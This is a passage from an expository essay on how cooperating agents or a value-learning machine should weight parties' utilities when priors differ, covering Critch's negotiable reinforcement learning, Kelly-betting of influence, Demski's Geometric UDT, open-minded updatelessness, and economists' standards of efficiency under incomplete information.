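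Neither Alice nor Bob believes in the coin, which links facts to values in a way that most people would consider a mistake. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, suggests that people may make the same mistake when they feel that observing the world has answered a moral question. Someone who acted on a mixture of several outlooks in a roughly Pareto-optimal way might feel this way as the weights on those outlooks shifted.

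If the parties' priors agree, Pⱼ(*o*) is the same for everyone and drops out of the comparison, which leaves the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem. Alice and Bob could keep a weight of 2.5 on Bob's utility after tossing a coin for the 10 units because both thought the coin was fair, and so had given either result a probability of one half. The weights also stay the same if the parties disagree only about matters that never affect what the agent observes.

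### A few days of weather

The shift in weights is easier to follow over several observations. Suppose Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8 every day and Bob gives it 0.4. They start with equal weights. It rains on the first two days and stays dry on the third.

| Weather so far | Probability Alice's prior gave it | Probability Bob's prior gave it | Alice's effective weight | Bob's effective weight |
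|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| rain | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| rain, rain | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| rain, rain, dry | 0.128 | 0.096 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Each wet day doubles Alice's weight relative to Bob's, and each dry day divides it by three. The order of the days makes no difference. Alice's weight approaches one if more than about 61% of days are wet in the long run, and Bob's does if fewer are. A month with 21 wet days and 9 dry ones would give Alice about 99% of the weight, although her forecast was too high. A party gains weight by predicting better than the others, even if it predicts badly. A party whose prior gave zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its weight.

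The policy stays the same throughout. Alice and Bob chose it before the first day, and it specified what to do after every possible run of weather. Effective weights let them work out what it prescribes on a given day without redoing the whole calculation.

One can also do the calculation with fixed weights. Each party gets a weight in each possible world, equal to its starting weight multiplied by the probability its prior gives to that world, and the chosen policy is the one with the highest total weighted utility. Later observations rule out worlds but don't change these weights. In the worlds that remain, more of the weight belongs to the parties that thought those worlds more likely.

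Keeping the effective weights fixed would therefore break the agreement. If the robot sees a red cake and still gives Alice and Bob equal weight, it cuts the cake, which isn't what they agreed. Alice kept to the policy with the fair coin by leaving the weights unchanged, but when priors differ, the effective weights must change for the parties to keep to theirs.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) published a later version of the theorem and built a simple agent that follows the rule, though Critch doesn't think people should necessarily adopt it. In an interview with Filan (2020), he said he values Pareto-optimality mainly because it makes cooperation more likely. If a plan could be made better for one party without making it worse for the other, the first party may needlessly reject it for an outside option.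 But he worried that the agent would in effect settle a small bet at every step, so that a party with poor predictions would have less and less say. He saw this as a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, and had no formula for balancing the two.

### Betting influence

Abram Demski's 2021 post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* applies the theorem to superrational agents. Demski supposes that they have solved their bargaining problems and settled on a Pareto-optimal policy, perhaps without communicating. This policy governs their own actions, rather than those of a machine built to serve them. The theorem covers any Pareto-optimal policy, so each agent still has a starting weight, and its effective weight follows its record of prediction.

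Demski points out that the weights move exactly as money would if the members were betting by the Kelly criterion. This is a gambler's rule for deciding how much to stake, and it maximises the expected logarithm of the gambler's wealth. If a winning bet pays *b* for every 1 staked and the gambler's probability of winning is *p*, the fraction of wealth to stake is

*p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*

In the cake example, suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5. At even odds, *b* is 1, so Alice should stake 0.9 − 0.1, or 80% of her weight. She puts 0.4 on red, and Bob puts 0.4 on green. Alice ends up with 0.9 and Bob with 0.1 if the cake is red, and the reverse if it is green. These amounts are their effective weights according to the theorem.

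When the cake is red, giving Alice all of it is worth 0.9 × 30, or 27, in the weighted sum, and cutting it is worth 20, so the robot gives her all of it, as the bet requires. The starting weights don't have to be equal, because any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same decisions.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove the general result for a market with any number of bettors. Suppose a share pays 1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If everyone bets by the Kelly criterion, purchases and sales balance when the price of a share is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Call this price *m*. A bettor who starts with wealth *w* and gives the event probability *p* then ends up with

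- *w* × *p*/*m* if the event happens
- *w* × (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*) if it doesn't

When total wealth is 1, this is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of prior probability. On the first day of the weather example, the price of a bet on rain is 0.6. Alice stakes half of her 0.5 on rain, and Bob stakes a third of his on dry weather. If it rains, she wins his stake of 0.17 and has 0.67, as in the table. If it doesn't, he wins her stake of 0.25 and has 0.75.

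Demski explains this more visually, using a table with a red side and a green side. Everyone puts down all their money, divided between the sides in proportion to their beliefs. Alice puts 0.45 on red and 0.05 on green, and Bob puts 0.05 on red and 0.45 on green. When the cake turns out to be red, someone pushes all the money to the red side, and the bettors share it in proportion to what they had bet on red. Alice had put down nine tenths of the money on that side, so she takes nine tenths of the total. Although she bet partly against herself, she ends up with the same amount as if she had staked 80% of her money on red and held the rest back.

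Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and held fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about how often an event would occur. The event occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, after which the wealthiest bettors were those who had put its probability near two thirds. The distribution of wealth almost exactly matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had started with no opinion about the probability and seen the same 15 rounds.

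Many gamblers consider the Kelly criterion too risky and stake only a set fraction of what it recommends. A commenter on Demski's post suggested that the argument would work equally well for them. If everyone uses the same fraction, the first round of betting produces the same price as full Kelly betting, but the weights move too little, which distorts later decisions.

Suppose Alice and Bob each stake 20% of what they have, a quarter of the Kelly amount. If the cake is red, Alice's weight is then only 0.6. Giving her the whole cake adds 18 to the weighted sum, while cutting it adds 20, so the robot cuts it. It also cuts a green cake, so both parties end up with 20 when they could have expected 27. Staking half the Kelly amount would raise Alice's weight to 0.7 after a red cake, which is enough here for the robot to give her all of it. But if half a cake were worth 24 to each of them, the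 robot would still cut it, although they would both prefer the bet.

Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount on the belief λ*p* + (1 − λ)*m*, a weighted average of one's own belief *p* and the market's belief *m*. An Alice who stakes half the Kelly amount is betting as though she were 70% sure of red. That may be wise if she suspects that Bob knows something she doesn't. But the theorem assumes that the parties have already taken account of each other's opinions and that Alice is still 90% sure, so a policy that treats her as less confident gives up some of her expected gain.

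### Selfish or altruistic bets

Demski found these bets puzzling. He thinks the main good reason to follow the Kelly criterion is that one's utility is logarithmic in wealth, but a coalition member's utility is usually far from logarithmic in its weight. The post *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* criticises other justifications, such as the argument that the rule makes sense whenever a gambler will bet many times.

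The cake shows how different the two can be. Alice gets no cake if her weight is below 1/3, half if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and all of it if it is above 2/3. An increase from 0.7 to 0.9 is therefore worth nothing to her, while an increase from 0.66 to 0.67 is worth 10. A selfish gambler would take these thresholds into account, but the Kelly criterion doesn't depend on them. Alice stakes 0.4, although a stake of 0.17 at even odds would lead to the same division of the cake.

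Demski concluded that the bets make sense only from the group's point of view. The members exchange weight to keep their joint policy Pareto-optimal, which makes these "altruistically motivated bets". He admitted this is counterintuitive, since altruists would seem to have no reason to bet against each other.

A commenter on the post replied that ordinary self-interest is enough. The bet is worth 27 each to Alice and Bob. If half a cake has the same value to both, they will selfishly prefer the bet until that value rises above 27. After a red cake, the robot's effective weights are 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so giving Alice the whole cake is worth 27 in the weighted sum. Because the weights add up to 1, cutting the cake is worth the value of half a cake. The robot therefore starts to cut the cake exactly when Alice and Bob would both want it to.

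The commenter also explained why the thresholds don't matter. The 0.1 that Alice keeps after a green cake reflects how badly she was willing to be treated in a case she thought unlikely. It isn't compensation, because influence isn't money. If a bet moves the weights without crossing a threshold, it has no effect, so she loses nothing. Demski's post similarly describes coalition weights as more like prices or exchange rates than like money, because members don't spend them to get things done.

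One participant in the discussion conceded the commenter's point because parties will selfishly consent to any bet that is a Pareto improvement. That is true, but a Pareto-optimal policy may not improve on the previous arrangement for everyone. The two tests give the same result in the cake example because Alice and Bob are in mirror-image positions.

They differ for the other Alice and Bob, who toss a coin to decide who gets 10 units and who gets 5. Suppose each is 60% confident of getting the 10. With a fixed weight of 2 on Bob's utility, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4 however the coin lands. If the weight starts at 2 but then follows how well each predicted the toss, it falls to 1.33 when the coin gives Alice the 10 units and rises to 3 when it gives them to Bob. The table shows what each expects, given their own beliefs.

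| Terms | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 2 on Bob's utility, fixed | 11 | 4 |
| Weight of 2 at the start, then moving | 10.33 | 4.67 |
| Weight of 1.8 at the start, then moving | 11.22 | 4.2 |

A selfish Alice would refuse to go from the first row to the second, because all of the gain in the weighted sum goes to Bob. Both would accept the third row, where the weight on Bob's utility starts a little lower. So the commenter is right that selfish parties can have good reason to bet influence, but they may first need to renegotiate their starting weights. Demski's reading fits better when the starting weights are already settled and a member accepts the shift to raise the weighted sum.

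### Applying the theorem to distant agents

Neither this theorem nor Harsanyi's determines the starting weights, so the parties still need a bargain or some other way to choose them. Even good weights may leave several policies tied, as with Oesterheld's cake, and some of the tied policies may be worse for one party than no deal. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly to break ties.

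Distant agents also have to estimate one another's priors. To work out how much weight Bob's utility function should have after three days of weather, Alice needs to know the probability his prior assigned to that weather, and he can't tell her. Even parties who can talk may have trouble, because they may be able to gain by misreporting their beliefs, as Critch points out.

They also have to work out which of their disagreements come from different priors. If Bob believes something because he has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, his opinion should change hers. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her starting weight in exchange for his information. A theorem by Robert Aumann implies that people who start from the same prior can't go on disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows the other knows them, and so on. When Filan asked whether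 this makes lasting disagreement irrational, Critch replied that the theorem's assumptions are far from true of real people. He doesn't think people start from the same prior, because they have different genes and cultures. He also doubts that they ever have common knowledge of a disagreement, because longer discussion always seems to reveal some misunderstanding about what they disagreed on.

Agents in different places will also observe different things. Suppose each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each agent's actions, as in much of Treutlein's work. Under the best joint policy, each agent then calculates effective weights from its own observations. If Alice's and Bob's forecasts apply everywhere, an agent that has seen one wet day gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.67, and an agent elsewhere that has seen one dry day gives it 0.25. Treutlein's theorem implies that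 such a difference would be wasteful if Alice and Bob had a common prior. Because their priors differ, the difference is part of their bet, and making the weights equal again would lower the sum the agents had agreed to maximise.

The hardest problem is that Critch's model may not suit superrational agents. Critch warns that the model draws a clear boundary between the machine and its environment, which makes it unsuitable for machines that others can copy or simulate, and some superrational agents may be able to predict one another. The geometrical part of the proof still works for them if they can randomise jointly over whole policies. The last part may not, because it assumes that an agent with an optimal policy always does what is best given its observations. That assumption fails in Nesov's game with Omega, where the best policy requires a payment that can no longer benefit the agent.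 In cases like this, the coalition has to compare whole policies using its original weights on parties and worlds, and effective weights may not lead its members to the right action.

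## The view that every party is owed what it would get after updating

A policy fixed before anyone knows which world is actual can leave some parties with nothing. This could happen to Complicatedism's supporters if helping their values turned out to be hard everywhere. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) also fixes the policy in advance, but guarantees that no party will do worse than if the agent had updated on what it learned.

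The parties in Demski's version are hypotheses about what humans value, each with its own utility function. He was thinking of a machine that has to learn human values and starts out unsure which hypothesis is right. The machine's designers have to decide how much each function counts, just as a group of cooperators does.

### Puppies and rainbows

In Demski's example, humans value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability. In rainbow-world, where they value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. In puppy-world, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. In either world, the other product is worth nothing. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine can tell which world it is in.

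An updateful agent updates on what it sees and then does whatever looks best, so it will make what people want. An updateless agent compares whole policies using the original even odds, so it might seem unable to learn anything. The table gives the expected value of the updateless agent's four policies under two assumptions about the utility functions.

| Policy | If each function values only its own world | If each function values both worlds equally |
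|---|---|---|
| Puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Puppies in rainbow-world, rainbows in puppy-world | 0 | 95 |
| Rainbows in rainbow-world, puppies in puppy-world | 95 | 95 |

If each utility function depends only on what happens in its own world, the updateless machine does what an updateful one would do. Its best policy is to find out what people want and make it.

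The last column differs because the utility functions are nosy, meaning that they also value what happens in worlds other than the actual one. If people value puppies in this way, a policy of making puppies everywhere is worth 90 for the puppies in puppy-world and another 90 for those the machine would have made in rainbow-world. With even odds, that policy averages 90, while making rainbows everywhere averages 100. The updateless machine therefore makes rainbows, and the puppy hypothesis gets nothing, even when the machine can see that it is in puppy-world.

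Demski argues that a utility function can depend on a world that doesn't exist, because one world can contain facts about another. Someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and mathematics arguably contains a description of both. A person has nosy values if they care about puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life, a mathematical grid whose cells follow simple rules, even when no computer ever displays those patterns. Beliefs can have the same effect. If Omega simulates rainbow-world and creates or destroys puppies in puppy-world accordingly, someone who cares only about local puppies still has a stake in both worlds.

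One could give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero. In an earlier online discussion, one participant called such preferences irrational. He compared them to learning that cows have feelings and concluding that eating cows would have been wrong even if they had none. Another replied that if people in some possible world had decided that torture is good, someone considering that world could reasonably hope they fail to act on that belief. Demski also thinks human values may well be nosy, so he looks for a rule that can handle such values.

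### Bargaining from the updateful policy

Demski's rule is the Nash bargaining solution, with the updateful policy as the disagreement point. The agent chooses the policy *π* that maximises

[E(*u* | *H*₁, *π*) − E(*u* | *H*₁, *π*₀)] × [E(*u* | *H*₂, *π*) − E(*u* | *H*₂, *π*₀)] × …

where E(*u* | *H*ᵢ, *π*) is the expected utility of policy *π* if hypothesis *H*ᵢ is true, and *π*₀ is the updateful policy. Each bracket is one hypothesis's gain. Demski says he chose Nash's solution mostly out of habit and would consider others.

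When the evidence is inconclusive, the guarantee depends on which updateful policy he uses. He suggests either maximising expected utility with the updated probabilities or picking a hypothesis at random, according to those probabilities, and acting on it. If the evidence leaves puppies at 80%, an agent that maximises will make only puppies, while one that picks at random will make rainbows a fifth of the time.

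In the original example, the updateful policy gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. In both worlds, each extra unit of rainbows means 0.9 fewer units of puppies, so neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses. Demski's rule therefore keeps the updateful result.

Trade is possible when the worlds are suited to making different things. Suppose rainbow-world can make 200 units of rainbows or 130 of puppies, and puppy-world can make 300 of rainbows or 80 of puppies. Both utility functions are nosy, meaning they count units in both worlds.

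| Policy | Rainbows | Puppies | Expected value with even odds | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful: each world makes what its people value | 200 | 80 | 140 | 0 |
| Rainbows in both worlds | 500 | 0 | 250 | puppies lose |
| Puppies in both worlds | 0 | 210 | 105 | rainbows lose |
| Puppies in rainbow-world, rainbows in puppy-world | 300 | 130 | 215 | 100 × 50 = 5,000 |

With even odds, the updateless machine again makes rainbows everywhere. Demski's rule instead has the machine make, in each world, what people in the other world value. This gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 more than updating would and the puppy hypothesis 50 more. It is still the best policy if the machine can divide each world between the two products.

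The rule must compare only policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than updating would, as Nash's solution normally requires. Otherwise, as a commenter on Demski's post noticed, two losses multiply to a positive number. A machine that made nothing would leave the rainbow hypothesis 200 worse off and the puppy hypothesis 80 worse off, for a product of 16,000.

The trade looks strange from inside rainbow-world, where the machine knows that people value rainbows but makes only puppies. People there gain because the machine would have made 300 units of rainbows in puppy-world, and they value those as much as their own. If the designers were wrong about this and people value only the rainbows around them, the trade leaves those people with nothing. The designers could protect them by adding a hypothesis that people value rainbows only in their own world. If the machine can't tell this hypothesis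 from the nosy one by observation, it must make at least 200 units of rainbows in rainbow-world, which rules out the trade.

### Honest and fair priors

Demski's rule produces a Pareto-optimal policy, so by the same geometrical argument as in Critch and Russell's proof, some set of weights on the parties makes that policy the best. Since each party is a hypothesis, its weight can serve as its probability. The agent therefore behaves exactly like an updateless agent with a different prior.

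Let *q* be the probability of the rainbow hypothesis. Making rainbows everywhere is worth 500*q*, making puppies everywhere is worth 210(1 − *q*), and the trade is worth 300*q* + 130(1 − *q*). The trade beats rainbows everywhere when *q* is below 130/330, or about 0.39, and beats puppies everywhere when *q* is above 80/380, or about 0.21. Any prior between these values leads to the trade. Weights inversely proportional to each party's gain give the rainbow hypothesis 1/3, which is inside the range.

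Demski uses "honest prior" for the even odds that the designers actually believe, and "fair prior" for the prior implied by the bargain. His machine uses the honest prior to work out what each hypothesis would get from updating, then acts as if it had the fair prior. He argues that the fair prior avoids the honest prior's risk of ignoring the correct values entirely.

Another weakness of the honest prior is that its recommendation depends on how the designers compare puppies with rainbows. If they double all the puppy numbers, the trade is worth 280 at even odds and rainbows everywhere is still worth 250, so the honest prior recommends the trade too. Nash's solution doesn't depend on the units, so Demski's rule recommends the trade on either scale, and the fair prior shifts to match.

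The result also depends on how the designers divide their uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose they split the rainbow hypothesis into two that differ only in some irrelevant detail. The gain in rainbows now appears twice in the product, so a machine that can divide up a world makes about 318 units of rainbows and 118 of puppies. To prevent this, Demski suggests a variant that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's prior probability, as Treutlein did with types of agent.

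The units in which gains are measured don't affect the best policy. This answers a commenter's objection that these exponents would favour improbable hypotheses when gains are smaller than 1.

The exponents affect how the hypotheses share the gains but don't change the guarantee. If the designers are 90% confident in rainbows, the variant yields about 359 units of rainbows and 91 of puppies. As their confidence approaches certainty, the number of puppies falls towards 80 but never below it, so even a very improbable hypothesis gets at least as much as updating would give it.

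### Possible selves that own property

This guarantee needs justification, because an agent that maximises expected utility often accepts a loss in one possible world for a larger gain in another. Scott Garrabrant's work on geometric rationality, which inspired the name of Demski's proposal, offers a justification.

Suppose you have $100 and can bet any amount at even odds on a coin that you think has a 60% chance of landing heads. Betting everything on heads maximises your expected wealth. Garrabrant suggests thinking of your money as owned by two possible selves in proportion to their probability, so the self who will see heads owns $60 and the self who will see tails owns $40. Betting all $100 on heads takes $40 from the self who will see tails. If each self instead bets its own money on the outcome it will see, the bets mostly cancel out, leaving you with a $20 bet on heads and a final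 total of $120 or $80. The Kelly criterion recommends the same bet.

Garrabrant respects these shares mainly because the selves can't compensate one another. Betting everything would be fine if the winning self could send money to the losing one, but it can't, so the losing self ends up with nothing. This reason is weaker when utility functions are nosy, because a party can then gain from what happens in a world where its own values are false.

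He also argues that with proportional shares, it doesn't matter whether one treats several people as one agent or as many. Suppose a friend also has $100 and thinks that tails is 90% likely. The friend bets $80 on tails, so your net bet together is $60 on tails. A third person with $200 who considers you and your friend equally likely to be right gives tails 65%, and so also bets $60 on it. If everyone instead bet everything on the side they thought likelier, your bet and your friend's would cancel out, while the third person would bet $200 on tails.

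The selves have something to bargain over when betting is costly. If a winning bet pays only 95 cents per dollar, betting separately wastes money on opposing bets and leaves the heads self with $117 and the tails self with $78. Garrabrant has the selves apply Nash's bargaining solution, with their probabilities as exponents and no money for either self as the disagreement point. You then bet about $17.89 on heads, which leaves $117 after heads and $82.11 after tails, so the tails self gets all the savings. If the disagreement point is instead the $117 and $78 that the selves could get separately, they share the savings, with about $119.34 after heads and $79.64 after tails.

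Demski's bargain likewise starts from what each party would get anyway. But Garrabrant gives a smaller share to less likely selves, while Demski's guarantee in the puppy example is the same however improbable puppies are. Garrabrant's argument therefore supports giving every possibility a share, but offers little reason to make that share as large as Demski's. Demski himself calls the connection weak, because his rule is consistent with maximising expected utility for some prior and he thinks Garrabrant's approach isn't.

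### What counts as a party

Demski's formula takes the division into hypotheses as given, and in some cases its recommendation depends on that division. In Nesov's game, Omega asks for $100 only after tails. If heads and tails are separate parties, paying leaves the tails party $100 worse off than updating would, so the formula forbids it. But if a single hypothesis covers the whole game, the formula recommends paying. In the symmetrical version, where Omega asks whichever way the coin lands, the formula recommends paying under either division.

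If Alice and Bob wait until after their coin toss for the 10 units and then apply Nash's solution, the weight on Bob's utility is 1.92 when she wins and 2.72 when he does. Suppose that each person in each world is a separate party, making four in all, and that nobody cares about the other world. In both bargains, one person can gain only if the other loses, so the weight has to depend on the coin. A fixed weight of 2.5, which both would accept beforehand, is ruled out because it gives Alice 8.75 when she wins the toss, less than the 11.31 she would get by bargaining afterward.

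Now suppose that Alice and Bob are nosy and care equally about both worlds. The two separate bargains give Alice a total of about 18.92 across both worlds and Bob about 9.28. A weight of 2.33 in both worlds would give them 19.14 and 9.32, so both gain by keeping the same weight however the coin lands. The reasoning is the same as for Treutlein's Theorem 6, with two possible worlds in place of two agents.

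Whether weights should change as agents learn depends partly on what the agents care about. Guaranteeing each agent what it would get after updating can force the weights to change if the agents care only about the actual world, but it lets them agree on fixed weights if they also care about other possible worlds.

### Priors that an agent can revise

Demski meant his rule to make an existing idea, open-minded updatelessness, more precise. The idea is to let an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence, according to LessWrong's reference entry on it, which Demski edited. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) introduced it in *Open-minded updatelessness* for agents who discover possibilities that had never occurred to them.

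Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. One driver can predict the other perfectly. The other driver knows this and plans to keep going whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee it and swerve. But the predictor keeps going, and the other driver realises for the first time that some predictors might never swerve.

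She loses 10 in a crash and 1 if she swerves. If she had given such reckless predictors a probability of *p* from the start, her expected loss from always keeping going would have been 10*p*. Her loss from swerving whenever the predictor keeps going would have been 1, because an ordinary predictor would foresee this and keep going too. She should therefore swerve if *p* is more than 1/10. An open-minded agent revises its prior to include the new possibility, works out which policy would have been best at the start, and follows that policy from then on. She asks only what probability she should have given to reckless predictors before the game. In ordinary updating, she would also treat the predictor's move as evidence about what kind of predictor it is.

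An ordinary predictor can exploit an agent who considers new possibilities. If the predictor doesn't swerve, the agent thinks of reckless predictors and swerves herself. An agent who ignores new possibilities can't be exploited this way but may crash into a reckless predictor. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that looks best by its revised prior and avoid such exploitation. They prefer to follow that policy and sometimes be exploited. They leave open how agents should set priors and whether agents should also be open-minded about their values.

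Demski defended open-mindedness in 2024 with a repeated version of Nesov's game. Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. At the original even odds, paying in the hundredth week is as good a deal as paying in the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expected many people to feel that they would eventually be throwing money away for the sake of a world that never existed.

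With bargaining, he could pay some of the time. Suppose Omega comes five times and you start with $500. If you pay *k* times, you have 500 − 100*k* dollars in the tails world and 500 + 10,000*k* in the heads world. An agent that maximises expected wealth pays five times and has nothing left after tails. An agent that maximises the product of the two amounts pays twice, which leaves $300 after tails and $20,500 after heads.

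In that calculation, the disagreement point was having no money. In the 2025 proposal, it is the $500 that each world has if the agent updates and refuses to pay. If the worlds are separate parties, any payment makes the tails party worse off, so the agent never pays. Demski had already noticed that the heads world has nothing to offer in return, and hoped that occasional payments might form part of a larger bargain. Without such a bargain, agents following his later rule lose the main benefit that being updateless was supposed to bring in this game.

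His other worry in 2024 was about priors that include nonsense. An agent's prior might give a 50% chance of ending up in a world run by lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the reward is big enough, an updateless agent with this prior will refuse to pay Omega on Earth, no matter how clear it becomes that there are no lizards.

The 2025 rule solves only part of this problem. Suppose the lizards reward people for burning their savings on Earth. Burning them might be the best policy under the honest prior, but the rule forbids it unless the Earth hypothesis gets something in return, because an agent that updated would keep the money. If the lizards instead reward updating itself, the updateful policy already earns the reward. The lizard hypothesis is then owed that reward, so the rule forbids any policy of paying Omega that would forfeit it, even though agents consider that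 hypothesis very unlikely once they have observed the world.

### Whether rainbows everywhere is a mistake

One commenter thought that the machine in Demski's original example was right to make rainbows everywhere. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is actual, there's no point in finding out, so the machine should make whatever is easier to make. On this view, the example seems wrong because it leaves out that real people want the machine to follow some good process for working out their values.

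Demski replied that "50% puppies and 50% rainbows" could describe either what people want or their uncertainty about what they truly value. He agreed that the machine should make only rainbows in the first case, but in the second, doing so would be an avoidable catastrophe for people who turn out to value puppies.

The commenter then asked whether nosiness removes this distinction. People who don't know their own values, but want those values satisfied equally in every world, still maximise expected value by making rainbows everywhere. Demski came to see the point, and said the disagreement was about whether to maximise one's best estimate of expected utility or to choose something one knows to be better by one's true values, whatever they are.

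This overstates what his rule guarantees. The rule does at least as well as updating by the true values, whichever they are, but it can do worse than making rainbows everywhere. In his example, people who truly value rainbows get 200 from rainbows everywhere and only 100 from his rule. The rule protects people who value puppies by giving less to people who value rainbows. Someone who really has even odds and a common scale for the two would turn down that protection.

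The commenter's argument is weaker when the utility functions belong to different agents. A person unsure of their values might risk getting nothing in exchange for a higher average. An agent that knows it values puppies gets nothing from that average, so it has no reason to join a compromise that makes only rainbows. Demski's guarantee therefore seems easier to justify for a group of cooperators than for the machine he had in mind.

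Another commenter suggested a simpler fix, in which the machine's only goal is to match its own output to the values it observes. This amounts to making every utility function depend only on what happens in its own world, and updateless agents learn without difficulty in that case. The fix won't satisfy people whose values really are nosy, meaning that they extend to what happens in other worlds.

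### Parties with opposite goals

Demski acknowledges a more serious problem, which arises if the designers add two hypotheses with exactly opposite utility functions. Whatever one gains the other loses, and the rule forbids losses, so neither can gain anything. Every product that includes their gains is then zero, and the rule no longer ranks the trade that gives 300 units of rainbows and 130 of puppies above the 200 and 80 from updating. This happens even if the opposed utility functions don't depend on puppies or rainbows. The exponents don't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

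A simple repair would be to leave out of the product any party that can't gain from any eligible policy, while still forbidding policies that harm it. The rule would then pick the trade again. But this doesn't work well when two parties are almost opposites and can each gain very slightly. Doubling a tiny gain raises the product as much as doubling a large one, so the machine might sacrifice much of everyone else's gains to increase the pair's tiny ones.

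The repair fails completely if some hypothesis is the exact opposite of the rainbow hypothesis, because any policy that produces more rainbows than updating does will harm a party, however improbable that party is. If every utility function has its exact opposite among the hypotheses, no policy can improve on updating for one party without harming another. Demski expects this to be common when designers use machine learning to generate the hypotheses.

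A group of cooperators can avoid this problem by admitting only agents who can gain from joining, since the others have no reason to take part. But when a machine is learning human values, leaving out a hypothesis could mean leaving out the true one. Demski suggests looking for a "winning coalition", a subset of hypotheses that very probably includes what humans value, and making the policy Pareto-optimal for that subset alone. Hypotheses outside the subset would lose their guarantee, so designers would need some way to judge which ones they could safely leave out before the machine had learned anything about human values.

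## Whether an agreement made before learning can bind afterwards

The updateless view and the view behind Demski's rule differ most over how to treat a party with bad luck. On the updateless view, the sibling who isn't hungry should give up the whole pizza, because both siblings would have agreed to that before the coin landed. On the other view, that sibling is owed half, because that is what they would have got by bargaining afterwards. Since at least the 1970s, economists have studied agreements made before the parties know their luck. Their work helps distinguish whether keeping such an agreement is efficient from whether anything makes the parties keep it.

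### Three standards of efficiency

Whether a rule is efficient depends on when one judges it. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which people's welfare is judged and in whether the rule must give people a reason to be honest about what they know.

If the parties can be trusted to be honest, three concepts remain. Under each, an efficient rule always picks the outcome with the highest weighted sum of utilities, but the concepts differ in what the weights may depend on. Let *t*ᵢ be party *i*'s type, meaning what it has learned about its own situation, and let *t* be everything there is to learn, including everyone's types.

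- Ex ante, before anyone has learned their own type, party *i* has a single weight λᵢ that never changes.
- At the interim stage, when each party knows only its own type, the weight λᵢ(*t*ᵢ) can vary with that type.
- Ex post, when everything has come out, the weight λᵢ(*t*) can vary with all of it.

A rule that is efficient ex ante is also efficient by the other two standards, but the reverse doesn't hold. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) prove in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* that, with a common prior and finitely many states, a rule is efficient ex ante only if a single set of positive weights exists for which its choice in every state maximizes the weighted sum of utilities. Otherwise, the parties could raise the weighted sum by changing only the rule's choice in one state. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive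 Compatibility* (2023) contains a similar result.

An equal split of the pizza is efficient at the interim stage but not ex ante. The pizza is worth 10 to the hungry sibling and 4 to the other, so an equal split maximises the weighted sum only if the hungry sibling's weight is two-fifths of the other's. Ex ante, the weights must be constant, so they can't meet this condition both when the older sibling is hungry and when the younger is. At the interim stage, a sibling's weight can depend on whether that sibling is hungry, so the condition can be met in both cases.

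The interim and ex post standards differ when neither party knows a relevant fact. Suppose the siblings are equally hungry, and the pizza is equally likely to come with mushrooms or olives. A whole pizza is worth 8 to the older sibling with mushrooms and 4 with olives, and the reverse to the younger. If they split it equally, each expects 3. If it goes to whoever values it more, each expects 4, so before the box is opened, both would agree to switch from an equal split. Once it is open, any change from an equal split hurts one of them.

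| Rule | Efficient ex ante | Efficient at the interim stage | Efficient ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pizza to the hungry sibling | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal split, each knows who is hungry | no | yes | yes |
| Equal split, neither knows the topping | no | no | yes |
| Half the pizza thrown away | no | no | no |

Arieli and colleagues also found a quick test for rules that use lotteries. The test counts the options that the rule might choose in each state and adds up the counts. Apart from coincidences in the payoffs, a rule is efficient ex ante only if this total is less than the number of parties plus the number of states. For example, if the siblings can't cut the pizza, they might toss a second coin for it regardless of who is hungry. This rule has two possible options in each of two states, so the total is four, which is not less than two siblings plus two states. The rule fails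 because each lottery requires an exact tie between the options, and the two ties require different weights.

If the older sibling had an 80% chance of being hungry, the siblings would strike a bargain that passes the test. If they carry it out by lottery, the older one has a 68% chance of getting the pizza when hungry, and the younger one always gets it when hungry. The lottery uses three options, and a weight of 2.5 on the younger sibling's utility justifies all of them.

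Arieli and colleagues point out that efficiency doesn't depend on how likely each state is, as long as each has some chance. Giving everything to the hungry sibling is therefore efficient even if the older one is hungry 90% of the time. In that case the younger one would be better off with an equal split, so a rule can be efficient without everyone having reason to accept it.

Efficiency can't settle the main disagreement either. Changing the weights after the coin lands is inefficient ex ante, which supports the updateless view for anyone who still judges efficiency ex ante. But once the siblings know who is hungry, both the equal split and giving everything to the hungry sibling are efficient, and moving from either to the other makes one of them worse off.

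### Information that arrives too early

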